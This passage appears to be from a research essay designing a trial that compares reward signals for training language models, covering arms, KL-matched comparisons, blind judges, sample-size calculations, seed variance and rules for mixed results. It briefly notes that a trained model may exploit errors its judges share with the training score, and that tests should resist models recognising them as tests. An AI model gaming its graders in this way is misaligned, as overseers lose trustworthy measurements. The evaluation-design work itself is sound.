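Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored fixed texts and did not train a language model with any of these rewards. They found that a reward model's family predicted its avoidance of stereotypes better than its rank did. A trial should therefore choose its reward model through short training runs and report results separately for each affected group.

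### Setting up the trial

Before running the comparison, the researchers should publish which outcome will be their main one and how they will analyse it. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and emphasise the one that favours their method. A suitable main outcome is the share of each model's answers to new questions that are judged wrong by people who don't know which model wrote them.

They then prepare four versions of one starting model, called the arms of the trial.

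| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None, but the prompt says to abstain when unsure |
| Preference | Comparisons by well-informed human raters |
| New score | The truth, harm or liability score alone |
| Mixture | The preference reward and the new score together |

The untrained arm shows how much a prompt can do by itself. The mixture shows whether the new score works better when it is added to ratings than when it replaces them.

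The three trained arms use the same prompts, algorithm, number of tuning runs and amount of compute, including the compute used to score answers. If the fact-checker can consult documents, the human raters should see them too. Otherwise the new score might produce better results only because it was based on better information, as may have happened in the shopping experiment with hindsight.

Using the same β in every arm would not equalize the strength of training, because the rewards have different scales. In the muscle example, the biased raters created a gap of 0.5 between agreeing and correcting answers, while a perfect truth score created a gap of 2. At β = 1, the KL distance from the reference model is about 0.03 after training on the ratings and 0.26, about eight times as far, after training on the truth score.

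The researchers should therefore save copies of each model throughout training and compare copies at the same KL distance. They can estimate the distance by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers. Some of that distance can come from longer answers or a friendlier tone, so the researchers should also match copies of the different models by how useful users find them on ordinary requests, then compare their errors. They should choose the copies on one set of questions and test them on another, so that no copy is chosen because of a lucky test result.

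### Judges and people outside the conversation

The final judges should include human experts and models that played no part in training. The experts see the answers in random order, without being told which arm produced them, and can look things up. If each answer takes nine minutes, as a short biography does for fact-checkers, checking 2,600 answers from each of four arms would take 1,560 hours. Model judges could instead grade everything while experts check 400 random answers from each arm, which takes 240 hours. The researchers can then use the experts' grades to correct for the model judges' mistakes. They need to do this separately for each arm, because the model in one arm may have learned to exploit errors that the model judges share with the training score.

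The trial also needs requests where the user's interests conflict with other people's, because none of these measures covers harm to outsiders. For the supplement advertisement, the researchers could recruit people with diabetes and show each of them a version written by a model from a randomly chosen arm. They would ask what the readers now believe about stopping treatment, then correct any false beliefs. If 4% of one arm's readers think they can stop treatment, compared with 1% of another's, then among 100,000 similar readers the first arm's advertisements would leave 3,000 more people with that belief.

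The trial should also include pressure from users, attempts to get around the safety training, and realistic conversations that a model is unlikely to recognise as tests.

### How many questions and training runs

Suppose the preference arm gives wrong answers to 20% of questions, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 17%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. If each arm answers its own independent set of questions, the number needed per arm is

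n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 · (0.16 + 0.1411) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,600.

Detecting a fall to 10% would take about 200 questions per arm, while detecting a fall to 19% would take about 25,000. The calculation covers one comparison chosen in advance. If the researchers tested three pairs of arms and divided the 5% significance level among them, they would need about 3,500 questions per arm.

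Giving both arms the same questions usually reduces the number. Only questions on which exactly one arm is wrong help to separate them. If D is the share of such questions, then

n = 7.85 · (D − 0.03²) / 0.03².

If the two arms' errors were unrelated, D, the share of questions that only one arm gets wrong, would be about 30%, and n would again be 2,600. But models with the same starting point tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers D. If only the preference arm is wrong on 6% of questions and only the new arm is wrong on 3%, D is 9% and about 780 questions are enough.

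Mistakes by the judge increase the number of questions the trial needs. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with people 82.3% of the time. If a judge with that accuracy graded answers as right or wrong, and erred equally often in both directions, a 3-point fall would be measured as 1.9 points. Without pairing, the trial would then need about 8,700 questions per arm.

The questions also have to be independent. Thirty claims in one biography are not independent, and neither are four versions of one question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 easy prompts in families of four, so it counts as only 136 independent families in a sample-size calculation. Rewording is still a valuable test of reliability. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts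 and related prompts.

Repeating a question gives a better estimate of how a model does on that question, but doesn't show how it would do on others. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) raised the number of attempts per question from 10 to 25 on a test with long documents, corrected two answers and updated the grader. The average margin of error fell from 4.7 to 2.6 points.

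More questions can't make up for too few training runs either. Two runs of the same method produce different models if the random seed differs, because the seed affects which answers the model samples and learns from. Suppose the true error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points even with unlimited questions, so a 3-point advantage could easily be luck. Detecting a true 3-point advantage with 80% power would take about six runs of each method.

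A trial with one training run per arm can show that one finished model makes fewer errors than another, but not that repeating the training would give the same result.

### Deciding a mixed result

The most likely mixed result is fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, because the model abstains more. Before training, the researchers should decide how many right answers it would take to make up for one wrong answer. If that number is w, a model's value is

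V = percentage right − w · percentage wrong.

Suppose the preference arm gets 60% right and 20% wrong, and the new arm gets 56% right and 17% wrong.

| Use | w | Preference arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz | 1 | 40 | 39 |
| Background research | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Medicine doses | 9 | −120 | −97 |

The new arm gives four fewer right answers and three fewer wrong ones, so it has the higher value when w is above 4/3. For medicine doses, both arms score below a model that never answers, which scores zero. Neither should be used for that purpose without further safeguards.

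Under one possible rule, the new score wins if its value is higher for every w that is plausible for the intended use and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero each time. It loses if the reverse holds. Otherwise, the result is mixed, and the researchers report the value of w at which the ranking changes.

Researchers should decide how large an increase in harm to outsiders they would tolerate. The new score should win the comparison only if the whole confidence interval for that increase lies below the limit, however well it does on other measures. Finding "no significant increase" is not enough, since a small trial could miss a large increase. The researchers should set a similar limit for any loss of usefulness on ordinary requests.

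Sometimes one model is better than another for any positive w. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave suitable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave false ones 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. In other cases, the better model depends on w. On AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and their net scores were about the same.

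The rule also has to specify how to count refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another model answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A trial should report safety refusals separately from "I don't know" answers, because reducing each would take different changes in training.

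### How the published studies compare

The table checks the main training comparisons against four conditions of this design. Dai and colleagues and Mu and colleagues come closest to meeting all four, but both kept human ratings in their main new method, so they mostly tested adding a safety score to ratings. None of the studies measured what happened to people outside the conversation, and none of their main results compares arms at a matched KL distance.

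| Study | Same start, prompts and algorithm | Arm trained on human preferences | Preference reward and new score combined | Graders separate from the training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (short answers) | Same start, but RLHF data not named | Unclear | No | Yes, two other judge models |
| Damani and colleagues (stated confidence) | Yes | No | No | Partly, answer keys from other test sets |
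| Tian and colleagues (long answers) | No | Yes | Yes, one after the other | No |
| Chaduvula and colleagues (reordered pairs) | Yes | Partly, labels from people and models | Yes | Partly, one test with its own answer key |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues (whole answers) | Yes | No, a judge model's ratings | No | Yes, for short answers |
| Liang and colleagues (hindsight) | Yes | No, simulated ratings | No | Yes, 200 users |
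| Dai and colleagues (limit on harm) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with harm labels from people | Yes, GPT-4 |
| Mu and colleagues (safety rules) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a blind evaluation |
| Yuan and colleagues (safe-completions) | Yes, in the controlled pair | No, refusal training | No | Yes, human reviewers |
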